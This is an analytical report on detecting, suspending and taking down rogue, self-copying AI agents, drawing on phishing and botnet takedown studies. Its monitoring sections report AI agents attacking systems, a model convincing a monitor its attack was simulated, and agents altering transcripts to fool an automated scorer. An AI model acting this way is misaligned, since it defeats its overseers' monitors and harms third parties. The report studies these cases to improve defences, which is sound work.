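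The company pays about $10,000 for each rogue session it finds. If prevention halved the number of rogue sessions, the company would still pay $100,000 a day, because nearly all of the alarms come from harmless customers. It would then pay $20,000 for each rogue session it found. Most of the cost of detection therefore doesn't depend on how many sessions go rogue. Detection in this example costs $36.5 million a year, slightly more than the total cost in the first invented example. Prevention would reduce that cost only if the company trusted its agents enough to monitor fewer of them.

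A company can also save money by making the detector less sensitive. If a less sensitive setting flagged only 0.01% of harmless sessions but caught 80% of rogue ones, the company would save about $90,000 and miss about two more rogue agents a day. The change would save money overall if each missed agent did less than about $47,000 of extra harm. At $1 million of harm a year, as in the first example, an agent does that much in about 17 days, so the less sensitive setting is better if something else, such as a victim's complaint, would expose the agent sooner. Waiting would cost more if the agent copied itself.

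Defenders can do better by concentrating on risky work. Six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first review were part of the three incidents, or about one in 23,500. Applied to those runs, the hypothetical detector would raise about 141 false alarms and catch nearly all six real cases, so about one alarm in 25 would be real. Checking all the alarms by hand would cost about $1,500. But a narrow search finds nothing outside the chosen set, which is where Anthropic's fourth incident was.

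Some detectors don't work well on risky activity because the legitimate and harmful versions look much the same. Anthropic's filters for cyberattacks would have blocked all three incidents the company tested them on. But the company doesn't use them in cybersecurity tests, where the models are supposed to carry out attacks and the filters flag too much.

False alarms can also hurt defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack with commercial AI models, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. noze identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face had to run the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead. A provider's count of blocked attackers would not show this harm to its customers.

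### Whether AI reviewers make detection cheaper

AI can check alarms for much less money than people can. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. People spending ten minutes on each transcript would have needed 1.5 million hours, which would cost $92 million at $60 an hour. No company would pay that much to look for a handful of incidents, so without AI the search would not have happened.

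AI also speeds up investigations. Hugging Face says that AI agents reconstructed the attack from the logs in hours, a task that would usually have taken people days. The work included decoding stolen data that the attacking agents had disguised. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets.

In the same invented example, suppose an AI reviewer costs 10 cents per alarm. It dismisses 95% of false alarms and 5% of real ones, and passes the rest to people. The daily cost falls from $100,000 to about $6,000. Over ten days, the number of rogue sessions that escape notice rises from about one to six. The saving seems well worth the extra missed sessions.

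Review is less worthwhile if the reviewer keeps making the same mistake. Anthropic's offline monitor, also a Claude model, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. Mythos 5 had written in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor believed this and treated the attack as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. Rogue agents that reasoned this way might get past every copy of the monitor every time and accumulate like the well-hidden agents in the earlier example.

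Hiding the reasoning from the monitor doesn't fully solve the problem, because the same monitor would probably have missed the internal research model's attack if that model had not noticed the harm and written about it. A company could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate whatever either version flags, but it would have more false alarms to check.

Wijk and colleagues had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as "often-unreliable". AI reviewers also depend on accurate records. OpenAI's agents believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts, and they found a way to make the transcripts show a different command from the one they had run. Wijk and colleagues found such alterations in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, all on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed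 affected the logs that its own monitors read. Keeping a record that agents can't alter should cost much less than an investigation.

People make comparable mistakes. When Anthropic's automated monitors flagged flawed training tasks, human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false alarms, and the tasks stayed in use too long. At OpenAI, people let the tests continue on June 27. AI reviewers are probably worth using for most of the checking despite their errors, because the realistic alternative is to leave most transcripts unread. Deciding whether to stop a test or close an account takes far fewer hours, so keeping people in charge of those decisions costs comparatively little.

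## Shutting agents down at the companies that rent out computing power

Once defenders have traced a rogue agent to a rented server or a paid model account, the provider can stop it in minutes by closing the account. But the provider first has to hear about the agent, check the complaint and decide it is worth acting on. Most of the evidence on how long this takes comes from phishing sites, which imitate banks and other companies to steal passwords. Researchers can measure from outside how long these sites stay online, and anyone who looks at one can see what it is. The public can't see what an agent's server is doing, so providers may well be slower to act against agents.

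### From complaint to suspension

Suppose an agent on a rented server is trying stolen passwords on a hospital's computers. The hospital can see which internet address the attempts come from and look up the company that owns it. That company may not know the end customer, because many small hosts rent their machines from larger ones. For *Behind the Curtain* (2025), Stivala, Mrowczynski and colleagues interviewed staff at 24 hosting companies and web agencies in 11 countries. One small host told them that it hears about abuse only through the company it rents from.

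Criminals can also hide the server behind a respectable company. *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (2026) found two internet addresses that each served more than 230,000 domains used in attacks. The criminals were probably using Cloudflare, a company that relays traffic to its customers' websites and so conceals where the sites run.

The complaint eventually reaches an abuse desk, which is a separate department at a large host and may be a single employee at a small one. Most of the people Stivala and colleagues interviewed cared more about evidence, such as server logs, than about who had sent the complaint. The malware-tracking project abuse.ch (2018) complained that a few hosts accepted reports only through a web form, which rules out automated reporting. An agent that attacks thousands of targets could produce more complaints than people have time to type into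 forms.

Nearly all hosts remove phishing, spam or malware when their staff find it, and tell the customer. Some take the whole site offline. They do much less about a weakness that nobody has exploited yet. Most consider the software on a rented machine the customer's responsibility, so they forward the warning and do nothing more. Earlier studies cited by Stivala and colleagues found that only 20% to 30% of such warnings lead to a fix. Self-copying agents need poorly protected servers, so leaving these fixes to customers probably lets the agents multiply faster.

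A suspended customer can object, but few kinds of takedown have a formal appeal. American copyright law does provide one. The customer can send a counter-notice, and the host must then restore the material within 10 to 14 days unless the dispute has gone to court (Moore and Clayton, 2008, *The Impact of Incentives on Notice and Take-down*). The paper also describes a 2004 experiment in which Dutch researchers posted a text long out of copyright with ten internet providers and then sent false complaints about it. Seven removed it, all within three days. Nobody objected on the customer's behalf, so the experiment doesn't show whether an appeal would have worked. Still, a business that depends on its agents could lose several days' work to a false complaint.

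A guilty customer can usually open another account under a new name, which is simpler than appealing. In *Examining the Impact of Website Take-down on Phishing*, Moore and Clayton (2007) followed a gang that ran fake bank websites on hijacked machines and bought domain names to point to them. When defenders removed machines, the gang added new ones almost immediately, perhaps automatically. It replaced domain names much less regularly, probably because buying them took money and effort. An agent that can open accounts by itself could replace servers about as easily as the gang replaced machines.

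### How long removal takes

Moore and Clayton tested reported phishing sites twice an hour for eight weeks in early 2007. The 1,695 ordinary sites in their sample stayed up for 62 hours on average, but the median was 20 hours. Hosts removed 57% of the sites within a day, while the longest-lived one lasted more than 17 weeks. Moore and Clayton suggest that removal depends on several separate conditions, such as whether anyone has noticed the site and whether the host has dealt with phishing before, so a site can last a very long time if all of them happen to favor it.

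Their 2008 study shows that the main condition is whether somebody with a strong reason to remove the site knows about it. They compared phishing sites that imitated two well-known brands with other kinds of illegal site:

| Kind of site | Average time online | Who tried to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing, known to the brand's owner | about 4 hours | the brand's owner |
| Phishing, unknown to the brand's owner | 4 to 5 days | nobody in particular |
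| Fake escrow agents, which pretend to hold a buyer's money safely | 9 days | volunteers |
| Sites recruiting people to launder stolen money | 13 days | volunteers, as a low priority |
| Child sexual abuse images | 30 days | hotlines and police |
| Illegal online pharmacies | 57 days | almost nobody |

Neither the law nor technical obstacles explain much of this. Child sexual abuse images are illegal almost everywhere, yet they stayed up for a month, while phishing sites came down sooner even though no law set out a procedure for removing them. The pharmacies used a network that constantly switched between hijacked machines, but phishing sites using the same technique lasted only four days.

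Whether these removal times are short enough to contain a copying agent depends on how fast it multiplies. An agent that pays a week's rent in advance for a graphics processor, and earns as much as the blogging agent did, multiplies if it lasts more than about five weeks. Hosts would contain it if they removed it as quickly as fake escrow sites, but not if they took as long as they did with online pharmacies. They would have to remove Guan and colleagues' worm within 2.3 days, and they removed phishing sites that quickly only when the brand's owner was pressing them.

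Fast removal still leaves a lot of harm. Moore and Clayton estimated that a phishing site had caught about 18 victims if it came down within a day of the first report, and caught eight more each day after that. At the average lifetime, that comes to 30 victims per site, or about $160 million a year across 9,347 bank sites at $572 per victim. If every site had come down within a day, the losses would have fallen by $64 million, to $96 million. By this estimate, a site catches more than twice as many victims on the first day as on each later day. In the model of the yearly bill, an agent does harm at a steady rate. If rogue agents also do more harm on their first day, later takedowns save less than they do in the model, and prevention is worth more.

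Late removal can still help. According to Threatpost, spammers kept sending new messages advertising about 60% of the phishing sites that were up after a month, so those sites were probably still deceiving people.

### Reports that companies don't share

Banks hire specialist companies to get phishing sites removed. These companies claimed to do it within hours, but Moore and Clayton repeatedly found that the sites lasted days on average. They discovered why by comparing the lists of sites that different companies had sent them. Often one company knew about a site imitating a bank, but the company that bank had hired did not, and the two didn't share their lists.

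*Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing*, a post on the Cambridge security researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper, summarises the results. A phishing site stayed up about five days longer if the responsible company never learned of it, and two days longer if it learned late. Using a rough model of losses, the researchers estimated that these delays put an extra $326 million a year at risk, based on the lists of only two companies.

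Eric Olson, a vice president at Cyveillance, one of the companies in this business, objected in a comment on the post. He argued that finding phishing sites takes staff and technology, and that the best companies would stop investing or leave the market if they had to give their findings to weaker competitors. This objection is reasonable if sharing is compulsory and unpaid, but weaker if the banks, which would gain the most from sharing, pay for it.

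Competition isn't the only obstacle to sharing, as the delay between OpenAI and Hugging Face in July 2026 showed.

### Why recent measurements disagree

Newer studies give removal times that range from an hour to several weeks, mainly because they measure different things. *INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025) studied domains that criminals had registered for phishing in 2023 and 2024. Registrars, the companies that sell domain names, took these domains offline an average of about an hour after they appeared on a public blocklist. Complaints to registrars made no noticeable difference, perhaps because registrars already followed the blocklists. But the sample includes only domains that went offline within a month, so it leaves out the slowest cases.

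*Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) found that domains were deregistered an average of 11.5 days after detection, or 23 days for "squatted" domains, whose names closely resemble real ones. *Infrastructure Patterns in Toll Scam Domains* (2025), a study of websites that demand payment for invented road tolls, found that the share of domains suspended ranged from zero to 98.1% across hosting networks. A high share doesn't prove that a host is vigilant, because criminals may put their most obvious scams there.

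Companies' own figures tend to look better than these. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (2025) points out that the median removal times in platforms' transparency reports start when the platform receives a notice, so they leave out the time before anyone complained. If compute providers report on rogue agents in the same way, their figures will overstate the removal rate.

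### What a provider gains by acting

Cheap hosting leaves little money for investigating complaints. Stivala and colleagues interviewed one person who described a "bajillion" tickets a day and another whose unit of about 50 people had hundreds of thousands of clients. If a customer pays $5 a month and an employee costs $30 an hour, ten minutes on one complaint uses up a month's revenue from that customer.

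Most hosts monitor their machines, but mainly to keep the service running. A hijacked machine that doesn't slow anything down or use more resources than expected often goes unnoticed. A rogue agent that rented graphics processors and paid on time would be even harder to notice, because ordinary customers also run these chips hard for days at a time.

A host also has to consider what happens if it suspends the wrong customer. Let *q* be the probability that a suspected customer is running a rogue agent. If the customer is rogue and stays, the host itself suffers a cost *A*, for example because other networks block its addresses. If the customer is honest and the host suspends it, the host loses future profit *V*. On average, suspension pays for the host when

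*qA* > (1 − *q*)*V*, or *q* > *V* / (*A* + *V*)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *A* is $100 and *V* is $200. The host should then wait until it is at least 67% sure before suspending the customer. Suppose also that the agent would do $20,000 of harm in total, and that a wrongful suspension would cost the host and the customer $1,000 between them. For society as a whole, suspension is worthwhile above about 5%. Between about 5% and 67%, the host does nothing, although suspending the customer would be better overall.

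If the host had to pay for all the harm, it would suspend too many customers. With *A* at $20,000, it would suspend anyone it thought more than 1% likely to be rogue, because it would still ignore most of what an honest customer loses. The Dutch providers that removed an out-of-copyright text acted similarly. A law that made hosts liable for rogue agents would therefore also need a penalty for careless suspensions, or at least a quick appeal.

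Some hosts do more to stop abuse than their finances require. One told Stivala and colleagues, "We don't want our machines to attack other machines." Others step in early because cleaning up a hacked site costs less than a long support call from its owner. Both motives help, but neither gets stronger as an agent does more harm to third parties.

### Stolen access to models

A criminal can run an agent on a powerful closed model without an account of their own by using a stolen API key, the secret code that lets software use a model at the account holder's expense. In March 2026 thieves stole such a key from METR, the research organisation that later helped to investigate OpenAI's agents. According to METR (2026), a researcher had put an AI-written web application on a personal server. A flaw in the application switched off its login check, and the thieves asked an agent running there for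 its key.

Over three weeks they used about $600,000 worth of model access at the developer's prices, though serving the requests may have cost the developer less. METR didn't notice at first because its own tests use models heavily and often produce odd error messages. The developer had given METR the credits free, so METR received no bill that would have shown the usage, and it had no way to set a spending limit on that key.

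Smaller customers can lose proportionately more. Maruccia, in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*, reports on three developers in Mexico whose key thieves used for two days in February. The thieves ran up a bill equal to about 38 years of the developers' normal spending. The developers said Google had not offered to reduce it. If the customer has to pay for a thief's usage, the provider has little financial reason to stop a sudden 455-fold increase in usage, even though it could detect one easily.

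Thieves can also collect keys in bulk. In May 2026 the AI testing company Braintrust told all its customers to replace the keys they had stored with it, after someone broke into one of its cloud accounts, according to Secure Blink's *Braintrust Confirms AWS Cloud Breach* (2026).

The thefts cost METR roughly $29,000 a day and the Mexican developers roughly $41,000 a day. A daily spending limit would have capped both losses and is one of the cheapest forms of prevention, since it costs almost nothing. But a limit low enough to stop a thief may also interrupt a legitimate burst of work.

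### Account bans by AI companies

The developer of a closed model can ban an account or key, which stops every agent copy using it at once, wherever the copies' scaffolds run. This is more powerful than suspending a server, which stops only what runs on that server.

Bans can still take time. Anthropic noticed the attack on about 30 companies and government agencies in mid-September 2025, then spent about ten days tracing it and closing accounts as it found them. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks of abusive users since February 2024. Google said in November 2025 that it had disabled the accounts of hackers, apparently linked to China, who had got around Gemini's safeguards by claiming to be in a hacking competition.

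These figures count removals. To calculate a removal rate, the companies would also have to estimate how many abusive users they missed and how many banned users came back. A rising number of bans could result from better detection or more abuse.

### Hosts that ignore complaints

Some hosts advertise that they ignore complaints, a service criminals call bulletproof hosting. Ricaldi, Kyurkchiev and Pekaric (2026), in *A Bulletproof Business?*, used software to sort 1.1 million messages from criminal groups on the messaging service Telegram, dating from January 2023 to March 2025. The software classified about 207,000 of them as advertisements for hosting, remote computers, mass email and similar services, and 38% of those as promising resistance to complaints or takedowns. When people checked a sample, about 77% of the messages labelled bulletproof made that claim. Many of the claims may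 also be false, since a host that acts on complaints can still advertise that it ignores them.

One Telegram community carried half of the advertisements. Closing it would remove many of them, but half of the ten busiest sellers also advertised elsewhere.

The servers are more spread out. VPNCentral's *1,250+ C2 servers mapped across Russian hosting providers in new Hunt.io analysis* (2026) reports that the security company Hunt.io found about 1,250 active control servers at 165 Russian providers in three months. These servers send orders to hijacked computers. Each provider had fewer than eight on average, so shutting down a typical provider would remove very few of them. Some of these providers may also be ordinary companies that criminals happen to use.

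When a host refuses to suspend an account, governments can cut the host off from its own suppliers. In February 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia imposed sanctions on Zservers, a Russian host that had served a ransomware gang. In July the US Treasury sanctioned another Russian host, Aeza Group. Sanctions freeze a company's assets in the country that imposes them and bar businesses there from dealing with it, so the company can lose network connections and ways to take payment. Aeza responded by moving some operations to Hypercore, a company registered in Britain that the Treasury sanctioned in November. Hosts, like their customers, can evidently return under a new name, although it takes hosts more effort.

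Pressure on hosts increased in the second half of 2025. Arnold (2026), writing for Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks spam and botnets, notes that some legitimate but heavily abused networks began to remove control servers more effectively. Police also shut down CrazyRDP, a bulletproof host in the Netherlands. Yet the number of control servers kept rising. Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update* (2025) reports a 26% increase in activity in the first half of 2025, and ICANN's *Emerging DNS Abuse Trends and Mitigation Strategies* (2026) lists a further 24% in the second. Removing a few bad hosts does not appear to have been enough to reverse the trend, though activity might have grown faster without the pressure, and some of the increase may reflect better detection.

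### Checking who the customer is

Identity checks could make it harder for a suspended customer to return. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and make their foreign resellers do the same. Companies would also have to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. A company with a good enough programme for deterring abuse could apply for an exemption from the identity checks.

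The department had not issued a final rule when President Biden left office in January 2025. President Trump then revoked the 2023 executive order behind the reporting requirement. The identity checks go back to an order Trump signed in January 2021, so the revocation did not remove their original legal basis.

Similar rules already apply to domain names in some places. Denmark's registry checks its customers' identities, and a European Union directive requires registrars to verify at least one way of contacting a customer. China's registry began requiring formal documents to register .cn names and raised its minimum price from about 15 cents to $10. Nosyk and colleagues cite research showing that spammers then moved to other countries' domains. The changes therefore reduced spam from .cn domains much more than they reduced spam worldwide.

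Nosyk and colleagues compared 31 domain registrars to see what attracted criminals. Registrars that checked an email address or phone number before the sale had 70% fewer malicious registrations, other things being equal. Those that let software open accounts or register domains automatically had about five times as many. The speed of takedowns made almost no difference, probably because a phishing site can pay for itself within hours. This is some of the most direct evidence that advance checks can deter criminals who are not put off by quick takedowns.

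The comparison can't prove that the checks caused the difference. Registrars that offered free security certificates also had 81% fewer malicious registrations, though free certificates have no obvious way of deterring criminals. Cautious registrars probably differ from careless ones in ways the researchers couldn't measure. Strict registrars may also put off honest customers, since restrictions such as proof of identity were associated with 63% fewer malicious domains but only about 19% lower odds that a given domain was malicious.

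The cost of checks depends largely on how many honest customers have to go through them. Suppose that a provider gains a million customers a year, of whom 100 intend to run rogue agents. Each check costs $2, and 1% of honest customers give up, which loses the provider $50 in profit per customer. Checking then costs the provider about $2.5 million a year. If it stops 70 rogue agents, that comes to about $36,000 each, well below the $160,000 that each new agent costs society in the first invented example. But if 60 of the 70 go to another provider, checking prevents only ten, at $250,000 each.

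A rule that covers every provider reduces this displacement, which is the best reason to make checks compulsory. Checking only customers who rent powerful processors would also save money. If these customers made up 2% of the total, the check would cost about $50,000 a year and would be worthwhile even if it prevented only one agent. However, this narrower check would miss agents whose scaffolds run on cheap servers and send requests to a model hosted elsewhere.

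Identity checks burden honest people in ways that don't appear in the provider's accounts. Some have no suitable documents, and some, such as dissidents, have good reason to stay anonymous. Everyone who complies has to trust the provider with a copy of their passport. Criminals can get around the checks with stolen identities, or with a key stolen from a customer who has already passed. METR would have passed any reasonable identity check.

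### Agents without an account

An agent that runs an open-weight model on a hijacked server has no account with the host, but the server's owner usually does. The host can suspend the server or ask the owner to clean it up. In the 2008 study, phishing sites on hijacked machines were removed as fast as those on free web hosting when the owner of the impersonated brand knew about them. But 22% of the hijacked machines were hijacked again within 24 weeks. Suspending the server also takes the owner's legitimate business offline, which gives the host another reason to hesitate.

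Hijacked household devices have no hosting company, and the nearest equivalent, the internet provider, has little incentive to help. If criminals run the agent on hardware they own, someone would have to find the building and seize the machines or cut their power.

Renting could also become harder to police. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, survey networks that pool computing power from many separate owners, where no single company may be able to remove a customer. They warn that combining AI agents with cryptocurrency and decentralised systems could produce "unstoppable autonomous agents", but they list which of these threats are realistic as an open research question. They also say that the costs of decentralised AI still need to be properly compared with those of centralised services. If decentralised AI is much more expensive, few agents that have to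 pay for their own computing power could afford it.

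## What happens after a botnet is taken down

Closing one server does little to a botnet with thousands of machines, so police and security companies usually try to disable the whole network at once. The value of a takedown depends largely on how long the criminals stay away. Some have returned within a day and others after ten months. A few botnets have kept spreading for years after their operators gave up.

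### What each method leaves in place

A takedown usually targets the servers that send the botnet its orders. Once police seize these servers, or the domain names the hijacked computers use to find them, the operator can no longer command the computers. But the computers are still infected, and the operator still has the code and the customers.

Defenders can also redirect the infected computers' traffic to a server they control, which is known as sinkholing. This lets them count the infected computers and warn their owners. The malware stays on each machine, however, and *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) points out that attackers fairly often find a way to reconnect.

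An arrest removes someone who could rebuild the network, but it leaves the machines infected and requires a suspect whom the police can reach. Only cleaning the machines removes the malware itself. This is slow because the machines may belong to a million people, and a cleaned machine that still has the same weakness can be infected again.

### Criminals who rebuild

Emotet was a botnet whose operators broke into computers and sold the access to other criminals. In January 2021 police from eight countries took over its servers, and in April they used the servers to delete Emotet from the infected machines. Ukrainian police also made arrests. Emotet returned in November, about ten months after the takeover, when the operators of another botnet, TrickBot, installed it on computers they already controlled.

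Lumma Stealer, a password-stealing program that criminals could rent, recovered much faster. In May 2025 Microsoft and several law enforcement agencies seized or blocked about 2,300 of its domains, but nobody arrested its main developer, and it was spreading widely again by July. Operation Endgame, a series of international actions supported by the EU police agency Europol, targets malware that helps ransomware gangs get into networks. DanaBot, one of the targets of its May 2025 round, returned after about six months.

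Operation Endgame continued in 2026. In June investigators acted against three malware services, SocGholish, Amadey and StealC. They recovered 27 million stolen logins (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'27 million stolen login credentials have been recovered'*) and froze €41 million in cryptocurrency (Baba Aissa, 2026, *Opération Endgame*). In November Europol and nine countries acted against Gootloader, CastleRAT and StealC again (Otto, 2026, *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*), and seized 235 servers (Zorz, 2026, *Operation Endgame malware takedown turns up over 6 million stolen logins*).

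StealC was a target in both actions, less than five months apart, which suggests that the first left part of it running or that its operators rebuilt it. The June action may still have done some lasting good, because people who learn that a thief has their password can change it even if the malware comes back. In November the police also cleaned 681 websites (Politie, *Internationale actie maakt netwerken van cybercriminelen onschadelijk*, 2026). Gootloader's operators had been infecting ordinary WordPress sites and pushing them up the search results to lure visitors.

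American and European authorities disrupted the Sality botnet on August 31, 2026. It had no central controller to seize because its infected computers passed orders to each other. *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* (Martin, 2026) explains how the security company CrowdStrike got around this. Each computer kept a list of "super peers", publicly reachable machines that relayed messages. CrowdStrike inserted false entries into these lists until the computers lost contact with each other and with the operator. Authorities also seized domains from which the computers could have fetched new malware.

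In *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*, Kapko (2026) reports that, according to CrowdStrike, the operator can't recover the network. But the operator is still free and could build another. More than 15,000 computers also remained infected, and the nonprofit Shadowserver Foundation was working with internet providers to warn the owners.

The takedown came very late in Sality's life. The botnet had up to a million machines at its peak, according to The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026). If that figure is comparable with the 15,000, Sality had already lost more than 98% of its machines, presumably in part because people replaced old computers. Kapko gives a figure of 11 million infected devices over 23 years, but The Brussels Times describes these as internet addresses, and one computer can use many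 addresses over time.

### Measuring the fall in attacks

When police announce a takedown, they tend to count servers and domains. To find out whether it reduced crime, researchers need a count of attacks before and after, and an estimate of how many would have happened without the takedown. They have both for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or a home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Sites called booters sell these attacks for a few dollars a month, often to teenagers who want to knock an opponent out of an online game. Researchers count many of the attacks each week by running decoy servers that attackers try to use to amplify their traffic.

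*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) modelled the weekly number of attacks from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for the time of year and a rising trend. The number fell well below the model's prediction in five periods, each of which matched a known event. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar method to two later waves of seizures. The last column of the table multiplies the size of each fall by its length, which gives the number of weeks' worth of attacks avoided if the fall was steady.

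| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration | Weeks' worth of attacks avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking forum closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
| Sentencing over the booter vDOS, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks | 0.7 |
| Takedown of Webstresser, the largest booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
| Sentencing over the Mirai botnet and other actions, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks | 3.2 |
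| Seizure of 15 booter domains, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 |
| Seizure of 49 booter domains, December 2022 | 20–40% | up to 6 weeks | 1.2–2.4 |
| Seizure of 13 booter domains, May 2023 | no clear fall | – | – |

Taking down Webstresser, the largest booter, prevented less than a week's worth of attacks. Closing the forum section where customers found and compared booters prevented almost four weeks' worth, although it did not directly shut down any booter. After the Webstresser takedown, attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled for four weeks, which Collier and colleagues attribute to revenge against the Dutch police, who had led the operation.

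*DDoS hide and seek* (2020), published by APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, is more sceptical about the seizures of December 2018. It argues that seizing booters' websites doesn't help victims, because the machines that amplify the attacks probably stay online. Three days after the seizures, one of the seized booters was among the world's million most popular sites under a new domain name. Collier and colleagues note that the study did find some reduction, but modelled only a few months of data and so couldn't account for seasonal changes. Their own data cover a longer period, which makes their larger estimate more convincing, although the data count only one type of attack.

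Vu and colleagues also tracked individual booters. In December 2022 the FBI seized the domains of 48 of the largest, about half of those then operating. Of these, 23 never came back. The other 25 reopened under new domains, half of them within 19 hours. In May 2023 the authorities seized 11 booters, nine of them for the second time, and all 11 returned, typically within two days.

The seizures damaged individual booters much more than the trade as a whole. Booters that reopened after the first wave attracted 80–90% fewer visitors than before, but the number of attacks recovered within about six weeks. Two major booters, which together accounted for more than half of the attacks that booters reported, survived both waves, and new small ones opened.

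Even the six-week fall is uncertain. The model allows for trend and season, and its coefficients imply falls of 39% and 43% in the two sets of decoy data, but only 13% in the booters' own figures. For one decoy set, the 95% confidence interval runs from 3% to 62%. Attacks also often dip around Christmas, so Vu and colleagues regard the measured fall as an upper limit on the takedown's effect.

The second wave may have done less because the first had already driven out the least committed operators. Those who remained were also better prepared, and the typical time between registering a new domain and reopening fell from eight hours to two. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* (2025), a summary of the study, argues that the aim should be to keep the market from ever seeming stable, and that reducing booters to niche services for committed criminals would be a success. That aim is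 reasonable, but it requires the police to repeat the takedowns indefinitely.

### The price of a quieter month

Police rarely publish what a takedown costs, and more often report how many countries took part and how long it took. The Sality operation involved authorities from four countries and Europol, and drew on police work dating back to 2017. A CrowdStrike researcher called it the most complex botnet takeover the company had carried out. According to Martin, for about eight years Sality mainly distributed a program with which the operator stole at least $150,000 in cryptocurrency, or roughly $19,000 a year. Preventing those thefts alone could hardly have justified the operation's cost, but infected computers also gave attackers a way into organisations.

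Technology may lower the cost of suppression. Investigators used AI to help disable more than 200 servers in the Endgame action of June 2026 (Schurter, 2026, *Wie Ermittler mithilfe von KI 200 Server von Cyberkriminellen lahmlegen konnten*).

The booter seizures of December 2022 provide a rough estimate of the cost of each month of reduced activity. The FBI, Britain's National Crime Agency and the Dutch police took part. Academics who worked with them checked every known booter weekly, while investigators bought test attacks, and American and British police arrested seven people. If this took 10 to 50 staff-years at $150,000 each, which is a guess, the operation would have cost $1.5 million to $7.5 million. Attacks stayed down for about six weeks, or 1.4 months, so each month of reduced activity would have cost $1.1 million to $5.4 million.

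During that time attacks fell by only 20–40%. At that rate, avoiding a month's worth of attacks would cost between $2.7 million and $27 million. Most of this tenfold range comes from the guess about staff, but the benefit is uncertain too. One set of decoy servers recorded about 20,000 fewer attacks a week after the seizures, whereas the booters' own counters showed 10 million fewer, so the cost per attack avoided differs by a factor of 500 depending on the count used. The estimate also leaves out the benefit from operators who left the business for good.

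The National Crime Agency ran a much cheaper campaign from December 2017 to June 2018. It bought search adverts telling people in Britain who looked for booters, which sell denial-of-service attacks, that such attacks were illegal. Vu and colleagues put the cost at a few thousand pounds. If the total was £5,000, the campaign cost about £830 a month over six months. Attacks on Britain stopped growing during the campaign, while attacks on the United States grew faster than before.

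The adverts halted growth only in Britain, so their cost can't be compared directly with that of a worldwide takedown. Britain received about 7% of the attacks, and scaling up the campaign in proportion would cost roughly £12,000 a month, still a tiny fraction of the lowest estimate for the seizures. However, growth resumed within a few months of the last advert, so the agency would have had to keep paying for this form of prevention. Similar campaigns elsewhere in Europe had mixed results. The British adverts probably worked because many potential customers believed that using a booter was legal, whereas few people who run scams can believe that what they do is legal.

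### Malware without an operator

The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008 and spread among Windows computers that lacked an available security update. Every day, each infected computer tried to contact 250 newly generated domain names. The attackers could send instructions by registering any one of them, so defenders had to block them all. A later version generated 50,000 names a day. A coalition of companies and researchers still cut off most of the botnet in early 2009, and the attackers eventually abandoned it.

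The worm kept spreading after the coalition blocked the domains. Asghari and colleagues found that infections typically peaked around the end of 2010, well over a year later. They then fell by 37% a year in the median country, which halves the number of infected machines about every 18 months. Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years.

Seven countries, including Germany with its national call centre, had organised schemes to help people clean their computers, but Conficker didn't disappear noticeably faster there than elsewhere. Internet providers may have ignored the worm because the attackers had lost control of it. Asghari and colleagues think ignoring it was a mistake, since 15% of the internet addresses they saw in GameoverZeus, a newer and more dangerous botnet, also appeared in the Conficker data. The schemes' lack of visible effect weakens the case for call centres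 like Germany's, which looked cheap per person notified. But this evidence comes from a single disabled worm, and much of Germany's work on Conficker took place before its centre opened.

Mozi, a botnet of routers, video recorders and other connected devices, is a closer parallel to a self-copying agent that nobody runs. Each infected device keeps a copy of the malware and passes it directly to other devices. In late 2023 somebody, possibly Mozi's creators or the Chinese authorities, sent out an update that removed the malware. But *MoZombie* (Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen) found an average of about 12,500 infected devices a day in 2025, compared with about 17,000 in 2022. Nobody seemed to be in charge, since the newest software flaw that Mozi exploited dated from 2022 and no new version or instructions appeared during the ten-month study.

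Mozi survived even though its infections were short. Half lasted less than about 10 hours, and the average was 49 hours. That average corresponds to a removal rate of about 180 a year, compared with about 18 implied by Mandiant's figures for human intruders. The number of infected devices stayed fairly level, so each infection must have led to about one new infection before it ended. Mozi therefore also spread at about 180 copies per infected device per year, close to the 160 implied by Guan and colleagues' laboratory worm.

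Many of Mozi's infections probably ended when someone restarted a device, which then caught the malware again through the same flaw. Restarting devices doesn't reduce the number of vulnerable ones, and new ones can appear. In September 2025 the number of infected addresses at one Pakistani internet provider jumped from 4 to 1,014. Mohammed and colleagues suspect that old, vulnerable devices had joined its network.

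One suggestion is to attack the backbone of the Mozi network, the just 83 devices that stayed active throughout a study of its address lists. Of the other devices, 71% had at least one of these 83 on their lists. Removing the 83, or filling the lists with false entries as CrowdStrike did with Sality, could stop anyone from taking control of Mozi again. It might not stop the infections, since each device can find and infect new victims by itself.

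### What carries over to AI agents

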